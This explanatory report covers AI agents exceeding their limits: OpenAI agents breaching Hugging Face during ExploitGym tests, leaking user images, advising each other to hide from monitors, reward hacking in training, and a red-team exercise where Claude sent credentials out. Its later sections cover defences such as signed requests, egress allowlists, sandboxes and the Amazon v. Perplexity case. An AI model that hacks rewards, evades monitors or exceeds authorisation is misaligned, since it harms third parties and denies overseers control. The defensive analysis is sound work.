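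Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know which model powered it.

These agents had separate tasks, and OpenAI had not given them a way to communicate. OpenAI found that they divided up the work on the message board anyway. Some looked for weaknesses, others searched for credentials, and others focused on coordination.

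Some agents refused. One judged the attack clearly unethical, and others objected when an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. Another agent stopped after noting in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation and continued. The message had the same effect as a prompt injection, although nobody had planted it to attack OpenAI.

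### User images and government sites

OpenAI began a wider review of its agents after the breach. On 25 September, it disclosed cases in which agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that in 53 of these cases, agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed, and the hosting companies had removed most of the images by then.

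The users whose images leaked had not opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, writes that OpenAI removes account details before training and filters out names and contact details. The company would not say whether the images showed real people. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), OpenAI could not notify the users because its privacy policy and technical methods prevent it from matching the images to accounts.

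These users had uploaded pictures to a chatbot. The chatbot's developer copied the pictures into its training data, and an agent working with that data published them. None of the users had connected an agent to an image host, and they may not have been using agents at all. An agent can therefore move a person's data from one service to another even if that person never connected the two.

OpenAI also said it had notified dozens of third parties whose security controls its models may have bypassed, or whose services they may have disrupted or harmed. Governments, universities and public agencies run some of the affected sites. OpenAI said a notification did not necessarily mean there had been a significant security incident. For example, agents used publicly available developer keys to read data from the US Census Bureau, and posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission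 elsewhere online. OpenAI found no evidence of a compromise at the Commission or of improper access to Census accounts. *OpenAI Says AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT User Images Online* (Pandey, 2026) lists communication with an external chatbot as another kind of case in OpenAI's update.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had broken into databases run by the national healthcare system, according to PetaPixel. Mills mentions a breach of an Australian government website and says the research organisation Transluce uncovered details of it. A break-in to health databases would be far more serious than most of the cases in OpenAI's update, but it is unclear from these brief accounts what data the agents obtained.

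### Tasks that agents could not solve

Before the breach, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

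Some of this difference would arise anyway, since an agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to ask for help. But agents were also more likely to use the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some had far more reasoning time than its public products allow. These findings suggest that many agents tried the permitted routes first and turned to others when those failed. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar impression from Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account. He thought the agent was somewhat cautious and was mapping out what it could do, rather than trying to break things.

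Most of the agents already had the flag, which they had worked out from code published on the internet, so the need for an answer does not fully explain the attacks on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the same code and a paper on ExploitGym led the agents to believe that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They kept attacking Hugging Face, sometimes for days, to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it, so the extra effort could not have improved their scores.

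Difficulty also appears to have been a cause in AISI's tests. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside its limits. But some agents that had all the instructions they needed also went outside their limits. Removing impossible tasks would probably have prevented some of these cases, but not all.

### Training that rewarded success

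Another explanation is that training had taught the models to take forbidden routes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scored highly, even if that behaviour was cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking.

OpenAI found examples in the training of the models behind the breach. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time there and also received a reward.

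OpenAI then searched records of the models' reasoning during training. Over one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents probed the systems around them more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of training in which agents had an official tool for working together and did better when they used it. OpenAI had also trained this model to be persistent.

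The order of events supports this explanation, since the agents used the package server for messages in training before they did so in the July tests. But the rising rates do not show what the same model would have done if training had never rewarded such behaviour. The problem also was not limited to one unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reports that the research organisation METR could not confidently assess GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often in its tests. Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, came from a different company, so any explanation based on training has to cover methods that several developers use.

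### Missing instructions

AISI gives a simpler reason for part of what happened in its tests: it had not told the agents to use the open internet only to download tools, or to leave real people alone. Before these tests, it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. The prompt limited which systems the agents could attack, but agents could read it as allowing them to use the rest of the internet.

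That reading is harder to defend in the other cases. One agent in the Hugging Face breach described its own actions as arguably unauthorised and possibly outside the intended scope, then gave the goal as its reason to continue. On DseWiki, agents advised each other on how to hide from human monitors, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought the activity was permitted. These agents did not lack information about what their operators wanted. An explicit rule might still have made them less likely to continue, since a model can give more weight to a clear prohibition than to its own guess about what is allowed.

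### Reduced safeguards

The cybersecurity tests also lacked protections that customers normally get. AISI switched off the classifiers, and OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its usual classifiers, system prompt and automatic review of risky actions. A system prompt is the standing text a company puts before the user's request, and the one in Codex encourages the model to stay within bounds.

After the breach, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how much these protections affect a model's likelihood of compromising infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that its production harness and system prompt can reduce that likelihood more than 100-fold. OpenAI was testing its own product, and its technical report calls the experiments preliminary. The report also attributes the drop to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to Codex's in another.

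A relative figure also does not give the actual risk. A fall from 50% of runs to 0.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% are both 100-fold, but in 10,000 runs the first would leave 50 compromises and the second would leave one. "Can fall" may also describe the best result rather than a typical one. Because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better instructions.

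OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks actions requiring special permission, on records of the incident. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But the agents in those records had already acted, so they could not respond to being stopped. In a live run, a blocked agent might try another route, which the reviewer would also have to catch.

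The lack of cyber safeguards explains little about why agents posted on the German wiki. The tasks that investigators identified there involved obscure questions about statistics, so a filter for cyberattacks would have had nothing to block in the questions themselves.

### Agents in ordinary use

These cases can't be used to estimate how often assistants that manage calendars or answer bug reports go beyond what they were given. The agents in the security tests were told to break into systems and had far fewer safeguards than the agents customers use, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release. AISI has found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

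AISI is also the only one of these organisations whose published figures include runs in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI searched millions of runs for misaligned behaviour and has notified dozens of outside parties, but dividing the number of parties by the number of runs would not give a meaningful rate, because one incident can involve many runs.

Most of the evidence on causes comes from the companies whose models misbehaved. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face breach independently, but Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms. The review covered roughly a week and left out part of the attack on OpenAI's systems. The investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, pointed out that such groups depend on the companies for continued access. The review may be accurate about the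 week it covered, but it cannot rule out causes outside that week.

A lack of reports from ordinary users is weak evidence that their agents never overstep. OpenAI's agents posted thousands of messages on a public wiki under names that included the company's own, and the public learned of it only in September, after outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages. Someone running one assistant at home is unlikely to search its records as thoroughly. If the assistant leaves a message on a stranger's website, neither the person running it nor the website's owner may ever connect the message to the assistant.

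A few cases happened outside testing. MJ Rathbun was one person's agent on ordinary accounts, and the bot that led to the theft of Cline's credentials was doing routine work on issue reports. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris described an agent with remote access to a user's computer that changed the computer's system until it no longer worked. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told Axios that an agent with access to a business's sensitive information could plausibly reveal some of it while carrying out an instruction, though he was not describing a case he had found.

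OpenAI's 100-fold result would apply to only some of these users even if outsiders confirmed it. The developer's assistant runs on OpenClaw, so if she connects it to an OpenAI model through the API, she gets the model without the harness and system prompt that OpenAI tested. Her own standing files replace them, and how much protection those files give depends on what she or the agent has written in them.

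## What a single website or platform can do about an outside agent

The owner of a website did not build the agents that visit it, cannot read their instructions, and often doesn't know that a visitor is an agent. The owner sees only a stream of requests, each with a network address and perhaps an account or a key, and can only answer or refuse them. If the developer's assistant starts leaving long, repetitive comments on other people's projects, the code host can restrict the assistant only on the host's own site.

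### Published rules for automated visitors

The mildest measure is robots.txt, a file that a site publishes at a fixed address. It names automated visitors and lists the parts of the site the owner wants each to avoid. Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994 for crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022), the standard he later wrote with colleagues, states that these rules do not control access. They work only if a crawler fetches the file, looks for its own name and complies. If it ignores the file, the server still sends it the page.

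To refuse a particular agent, the site owner also needs a name to list in robots.txt. In September 2026, Amazon wanted to keep out Muse, a personal assistant from Meta that can shop for its user. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026), Meta's list of its crawlers had five names, none for Muse. Amazon used the file to ask 99 named agents to stay off the entire site, including Google's shopping agent and three of Meta's crawlers. Its general rules for crawlers not named in the file closed the cart, sign-in and account pages but left product pages open. An agent that gives its name may therefore get less access than one that doesn't.

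Companies also disagree about which visitors the file covers. OpenAI says the file may not apply to the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT, according to the headline of another Search Engine Journal article. One argument for this view is that fetching a page to answer one person's question is more like browsing than bulk collection.

If the forum's owner adds a rule against the developer's assistant and the assistant complies, it loses access only to that forum. It can still read about the same bugs on other sites where people discuss them.

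### Rate limits, bans and revoked keys

A rate limit caps how many requests a site will accept from one account, key or network address in a given period. The server refuses requests above the cap, usually with the code 429, and may include how long to wait in its reply. This prevents overload and gives moderators time to react to a flood of posts, but an agent that works slowly never reaches the cap. The 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents made on DseWiki in about two months average about 250 a day, or one every six minutes across all accounts. A limit of one edit per minute for each account would have cut off any bursts but allowed that average. The owner of a quiet wiki like this could have set a much stricter limit with little inconvenience to its users, but the same limit on a busy code host would soon block its most active human users.

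After a ban, nobody can use the account to post or read private pages, but the agent or its operator may be able to open another. Sites can make a banned account harder to replace by asking for a phone number or delaying a new account's first post, but these measures also discourage some people from joining. Banning a network address can block other people too, because many people in an office or on a mobile network may share one address.

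Revoking an API key is narrower than a ban, since it stops the programs that use the key but leaves the person's own login working. If the code host revokes the developer's key but the assistant can also use a browser where she is logged in, it keeps all 20 paths. Without that browser, it can no longer comment or change code there, but it can still read public pages, and 15 paths remain. Revocation may also take a while to have full effect, because some servers accept a signed token until it expires without checking with the authorisation server that it is still valid.

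### Reviewing contributions

A site can also hold each contribution until a person approves it. The reviewer judges the contribution itself, so this works even if nobody knows whether an agent wrote it. In the AISI tests, a maintainer's review kept an agent's malicious code out of an open-source project.

Review takes a lot of time. If each submission needs 15 minutes and agents send 40 a day, a project needs ten hours of review daily, perhaps much of it from volunteers. Matplotlib's rule that a person must be able to explain each contribution reduces this load, but only if contributors are honest or maintainers can spot those who aren't. Review also doesn't affect what an agent does after it is rejected. MJ Rathbun, for example, posted on its own blog.

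### Detecting automated browsers

An agent that uses a browser may have no API key to revoke, and its operator may not want to disclose that it is an agent. The site then has to infer whether the visitor is a person or a program. Detection software may check how quickly and regularly the visitor clicks, whether the browser's technical details are consistent with each other, and whether the network address belongs to a data centre. None of these signs is conclusive, because some people browse through a company network and some people with disabilities use software that clicks for them.

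Even an accurate detector can flag more people than agents if agents are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sessions on a site involve agents, and that the detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 90 agents and 99 people. If the site blocks every flagged session, it turns away those 99 people. It could instead show flagged users a puzzle or ask them to log in again, but an agent may pass these checks and a person may find them annoying.

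Amazon told Meta's Muse assistant apart from ordinary shoppers, even though Muse controls a real browser and Meta had announced that its browsing would appear as the user's own activity. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon blocked Muse on security, privacy and transparency grounds. Users who sent Muse to the store got a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon could thus refuse the agent without closing the customer's account. According to Search Engine Journal, nobody has explained how Amazon recognised Muse. Muse's network address may have been a clue, since the assistant runs in the cloud and not on the shopper's device.

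Other sites may not be able to do the same. In an earlier lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, Amazon said it had to build new detection systems to filter out the browser's automated traffic, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. A volunteer who runs a wiki is unlikely to build such systems. Even when a large store blocks Muse, Muse's users can still send it to other stores.

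### Signing requests

Detection would be easier if agents identified themselves. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests. This is simple to do, but any program can send the same text, so it doesn't prove who sent the request.

Web Bot Auth is a proposal for labels that other parties can't forge. It works as follows:

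1. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, in a file on its own website.
2. When the agent is about to send a request, the company's software writes a short text with the name of the destination site, the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It signs this text with the private key.
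3. The software adds the signature to the request, along with a list of what it signed and usually the address of the published key.
4. The site fetches the public key, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature. The check fails if someone without the private key made the signature, or changed any part of the text afterwards.
5. The site confirms that the signature hasn't expired and decides what it will let this company's agents do.

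The signed text includes the destination's name so that a dishonest site can't reuse a signature it has received to impersonate the agent elsewhere. The expiry time limits how long someone could reuse a copied signature on the same site.

Engineers at Google and Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, wrote the main draft of the specification. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group to develop it. The specification was still a draft at the end of that year, but it builds on a finished standard, *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024). Early adopters included OpenAI, which began signing requests from ChatGPT's agent; Cloudflare, which began recognising signed agents for its customers; and Amazon's cloud division, which offered signing in a preview for browser agents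 that it hosts.

Adoption was still incomplete in September 2026. Muse had reached the top of the download charts, according to SC Media, and Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself at all.

### Which company, which user and what permission

A valid signature from OpenAI shows a site that OpenAI's software sent the request. It doesn't show which user the agent is working for, whether that user asked for the request, or which of the company's agents sent it. If one agent posts spam, the site must either block all of OpenAI's agents or tolerate the spam, unless it has some other way to identify the one responsible.

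*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier. People who deal with that instance could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it causes harm. A code-hosting site could then block a single assistant that leaves repetitive comments and report it to the right company. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where agents can have a large impact, such as when they make payments or contact people.

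*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth with three linked tokens so that a website can check what a user has allowed an agent to do. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records that the user has authorised the agent and within what limits. For example, a developer could authorise her assistant to comment on bug reports in one project until Friday. The code host would check all three tokens and refuse a request to delete the project or to comment on Saturday.

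| What the agent presents | Company behind the agent | User | What the user allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text label | Claimed but not proven | Unknown | Unknown |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Proven | Unknown | Unknown |
| Logged-in browser session | Unknown | The account's owner | Unknown |
| OAuth access token | The client program that requested the token | The account's owner | The token's scope |
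| South and colleagues' three tokens | Identified by the agent's token | Identified by the user's token | The limits in the delegation token |

None of these methods shows that an agent will behave well. If a planted forum post leads the assistant to write a misleading comment on the right project before Friday, the comment passes every check. If OpenAI's agents had signed each of their edits on DseWiki, the edits would have been just as unwelcome, but the wiki's owner would have known immediately whom to contact.

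A site cannot make an agent sign its requests. An unsigned agent in the user's own browser can look like an ordinary visitor, so a site that wants to admit only signed agents must either detect the unsigned ones or require some proof from every visitor, including people.

### What compulsory identification would cost

If each agent had one permanent ID, the sites it visited could combine their records into a history of what its user reads and buys. A new ID for each session would make this harder, but sites would also find it harder to recognise an agent they had already refused. Either way, a site learns that a visitor uses an agent and which company's it is, and might charge that visitor more or offer a worse service.

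Requiring agents to identify themselves would affect who can build one. A large company can publish a key and persuade major sites to accept it, but a student who writes a small program to compare bus timetables may have nobody to vouch for it, even if anyone can create a key. The companies that check signatures for thousands of sites would gain considerable influence over which agents work on the web.

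Identification also helps a site refuse competitors' agents. Amazon sells its own shopping assistant and, according to PYMNTS, earned roughly $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025. Agents that shop for a user can bypass those advertisements. Amazon's robots.txt file already disallows a long list of named agents, so a rival agent that identified itself could expect to be refused too. Search Engine Journal notes that Buy for Me, Amazon's own agent for buying from other stores, identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so Amazon already does what it is asking Meta to do. Still, an agent's maker gains little from identifying the agent if the site then refuses it.

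### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity is the main case so far on whether a user may bring an agent to a site that doesn't want it. The Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log into a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, and that Perplexity then resumed it with its agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.

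Amazon brought its main claim against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law of 1986, and added a claim under a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity had covertly entered private customer accounts, created security risks and ignored repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. In Amazon's view, the customer's permission was not enough, because the computers belonged to Amazon.

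Perplexity replied that only its users had gained access to Amazon's servers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity also argued that the CFAA does not stop companies from visiting publicly available websites. It accused Amazon of trying to protect its advertising and warned that if Amazon won, any platform could block outside agents regardless of what its users wanted.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using agents to enter the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. Perplexity also had to destroy the data its agents had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces the reasoning to Facebook v. Power Ventures, an earlier case,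 and the principle that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users consent to it. A letter from Amazon demanding that Perplexity stop was enough to revoke its access.

The order never took full effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put it on hold on 17 March during Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). Several civil-liberties and technology groups then filed briefs supporting Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote one with Mozilla, EleutherAI and two other organisations (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026), and the Knight First Amendment Institute joined another by the ACLU (*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026).

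### The appeal ruling

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to such agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). To win, Amazon would have to prove that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The judges concluded that Amazon would probably fail to prove the first of these.

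Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Perplexity's Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the user's computer contacts Amazon directly. In the Power Ventures case, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

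The judges read "access" to mean entering a computer system, and held that only a person or an organisation can do this under the law. They described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Since users operated this tool on their own computers, the users were the ones who entered Amazon's system. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and they applied the rule that unclear criminal laws should be read narrowly.

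The judges were also unconvinced by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a shopper, but the judges found this weak and abstract. Amazon's security concerns did not persuade them either.

EFF welcomed the decision because large companies too often use the CFAA against developers who only make tools for visiting websites in new ways. But the ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, or whether it could be liable under other laws. The law firm ZwillGen adds that they left open the possibility that a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one accessing a site.

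The judges also did not order Amazon to let agents in. In a footnote, they wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. These terms are a contract with the shopper, so if a shopper breaks them by using an agent, Amazon's claim may be against the shopper. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that if many sites adopted such terms, people could incur serious legal liability without meaning to. He also acknowledged that Amazon had clearly stated it did not want these agents, and that site owners need some legal means of keeping out hostile visitors.

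On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, leaving its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. No judge had asked for a vote on rehearing.

### Muse and the amended lawsuit

Amazon began blocking Muse ten days later, after Meta declined to remove the store from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared Muse to food delivery apps. She said such apps should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also objected that Muse appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that the credentials stay in a separate virtual machine for each user, and that the agent works with stand-ins, which software swaps for the real credentials as a request leaves the machine. Search Engine Journal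 found no independent check of Meta's account and no published evidence for Amazon's claim.

If the dispute over Muse went to court, the August ruling might not protect Meta. Comet's requests come from the shopper's computer, while Muse's come from a cloud machine that Meta provides. Cooley warns that agents carry a greater legal risk when they don't go through the user's computer. Meta could answer that the user is still the one shopping, because each user has a dedicated machine and gives the instructions.

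Goldman discusses two older cases that support different conclusions. In a case about Cablevision's remote video recorder, the court treated customers as the ones who made the recordings because they pressed the button. But in 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, which, as Goldman understands it, supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and relayed their purchase requests through network addresses associated with RMG.

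On 21 September, the day after the first Muse users ran into the block, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Amazon accused the company of misleading the Ninth Circuit and claimed that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it had told the judges, according to Constantin. Perplexity asked for a dismissal. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable.

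*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims. The August ruling relied on evidence that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the outcome may depend on whether that is also true on iPhones and iPads.

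## Limiting where an agent can connect

Amazon can block Muse from its own store but not from other sites. An agent's operator can restrict all of the agent's connections at once, because every request leaves from the machine where the agent runs. Egress control does this with rules, enforced outside the model, about which network addresses that machine may contact. The rules are often an allowlist, which permits only the destinations it names.

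### From the sandbox to the proxy

For egress control to work, the agent's machine must have no direct route to the internet. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code does this on a user's computer. The agent's commands run in a sandbox that can connect to the outside only through a proxy, a program that receives requests and passes them on. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so commands can send it requests but can't change its rules. The same limits apply to any program that a command starts.

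The proxy checks the domain each request is for, such as github.com. Some proxies also check the request's type, which shows whether it is labeled as fetching a page or sending something. The proxy can forward the request, refuse it, or hold it while the user decides. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code starts with an empty list of allowed domains and asks the user the first time a command needs a new one. A company can turn these questions off for its staff, so that the proxy blocks any domain the company hasn't listed.

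A forum post might cause the model to try to send the developer's mail to an attacker's website, but the proxy would still check the address against the list. This protection fails if the agent can edit the list. Christodorescu and colleagues described a coding agent that could edit its own settings. To prevent such edits, Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing Claude Code's settings files.

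Anthropic stresses that limits on an agent's network access need to come with limits on its file access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret keys it finds on the machine, and an agent that can change any file could alter the system to give itself network access.

### An allowlist for the assistant

Suppose the developer runs her assistant on such a machine, with a proxy that can see both the destination and the type of each request. Her allowlist, with invented addresses, might look like this:

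| Destination | Fetching | Sending |
|---|---|---|
| forum.example | Allow | Refuse |
| news.example | Allow | Refuse |
| mail.example | Allow | Ask |
| calendar.example | Allow | Allow |
| code.example | Allow | Allow |
| social.example | Allow | Ask |
| Anything else | Refuse | Refuse |

During the login-bug errand, the model writes a comment for a bug report, and the harness turns it into a request that sends the text to code.example. The proxy forwards the request because the list allows sending to this site. When the assistant tries to send the four emails, the developer gets a question about each one.

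Suppose one of the bug reports includes instructions to run a command. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which such a command seems to reproduce a fault but actually sends part of the project's change history to a stranger's server. If the assistant runs it, the command tries to contact collector.example. That address isn't on the list, so the proxy applies the last row and refuses the connection, and the data stays on the machine.

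The list leaves all 20 of the assistant's cross-service paths open, because it permits everything the developer meant the assistant to do. But it helps keep that number from growing, because the assistant can't open password-reset pages for her other accounts or register on new sites. The assistant can still publish on her website by changing a file on the code host, because the code host makes the connection to the website.

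### Settings from no network to full access

The list is one of several settings an operator can choose:

| Setting | What the assistant could do | How private data could still leave |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Work on files already on its machine | In files that someone later moves elsewhere |
| Fixed list of sites | The whole login-bug errand, if the list covers the services it needs | Through any listed site that accepts or records text |
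| Cached pages or a search index | Read public discussions of the bug, but not private mail | In search terms, which the index's operator receives |
| Open reading, restricted sending | Read any public page and send only where the rules permit | In the addresses of the pages it requests |
| Full access | The whole errand and anything else online | To any site that accepts its requests |

OpenAI turns the network off by default in Codex. When Codex works in OpenAI's cloud, setup scripts first install what the project needs with full internet access, and then the agent runs without it. The Codex app and command-line program also keep the network off for commands unless the user enables it. An optional proxy can then limit where those commands, and any programs they start, can connect. Keeping the network off works well for fixing code that is already on the machine, but the login-bug errand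 is almost entirely calls to other services.

Users of the cloud version can also build a list from scratch, start with a preset list of about 70 domains for common software packages, or allow every site. A separate option limits the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch pages or information about them. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take trial and error. If the list omits a domain that a package download needs, the download fails and the agent may spend time looking for a fault in the project.

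An agent can read a cached copy of a page, which another program fetched earlier. The agent sends no request to the website, so it can't leave text there. Using cached copies would have prevented the posts on DseWiki if, as researchers believe, OpenAI's agents made them through tools meant only for reading. But cached pages may be out of date, so the assistant could find last month's discussion of the bug and might miss this morning's reply. Caches also usually exclude anything behind a login.

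An agent in a sandbox may still have access to the internet. E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, says its sandboxes protect the user's own machine but can reach the open internet unless the user adds network rules. AISI's sandbox in July worked similarly.

### When a person has to approve

The "ask" option lets an operator permit a connection without deciding about it in advance. Meta uses this for Muse. According to Meta (2026), a second agent called Sentinel runs separately from Muse on the same cloud machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel looks for a policy that covers the outgoing traffic and asks the user if it finds none. It can also block a request. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users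 can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

Meta's announcement contains no figures on how often Sentinel wrongly allows or blocks a request. Misleading text can't change how a fixed list treats an address, but it might affect Sentinel's decisions if some of them rely on a model's judgement. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injections occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch.

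Users can also approve more than they realise. Mint reports that in September, Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb had expected Muse to keep asking him about offers, but later realised that he had chosen "Always" for a permission. Meta said Muse had not breached its privacy controls and that the company would make the prompt clearer.

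People may also stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Meta's executives were also concerned that people would stop reading Muse's prompts, so Muse asks about sensitive actions but continues lower-risk tasks once the user has authorised them.

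In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, so users could give each remaining prompt more thought. The figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude followed the instruction in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect. A proxy that blocked connections to the outside server, or a rule that denied access to the credentials file, would have stopped the theft no matter who gave the instruction.

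All 25 runs used the same prompt, so 96% is not a general success rate for such attacks. Anthropic reports much lower rates on a prompt injection benchmark, where single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time and 100 adaptive attempts raised this to about 5–6%. A model that is good at resisting instructions planted in a web page can still follow malicious instructions that its user pastes in.

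Anthropic also considers whether users can judge what they are approving. A developer can usually tell whether a shell command is safe. The company doesn't expect this of office workers who use Claude Cowork, its agent for general work. Cowork therefore runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and network limits.

### Checking the whole address

An agent that can only read may still leak data through the addresses of the pages it opens. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites doesn't solve this. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start on a trusted site and end on an attacker's. A strict list also produces many false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings.

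ChatGPT instead checks whether a separate crawler has already found the exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts, so any address it has found existed independently of the user's conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's private data. ChatGPT can open these addresses automatically. If the crawler hasn't found the address, ChatGPT looks for another site or shows the user a warning.

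OpenAI uses the same mechanism in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research, its tool for longer investigations. Before ChatGPT passes on something it learned in the conversation, the user can see the information and decide whether to send it. OpenAI requires confirmation for every link to websites that ask it not to catalogue them.

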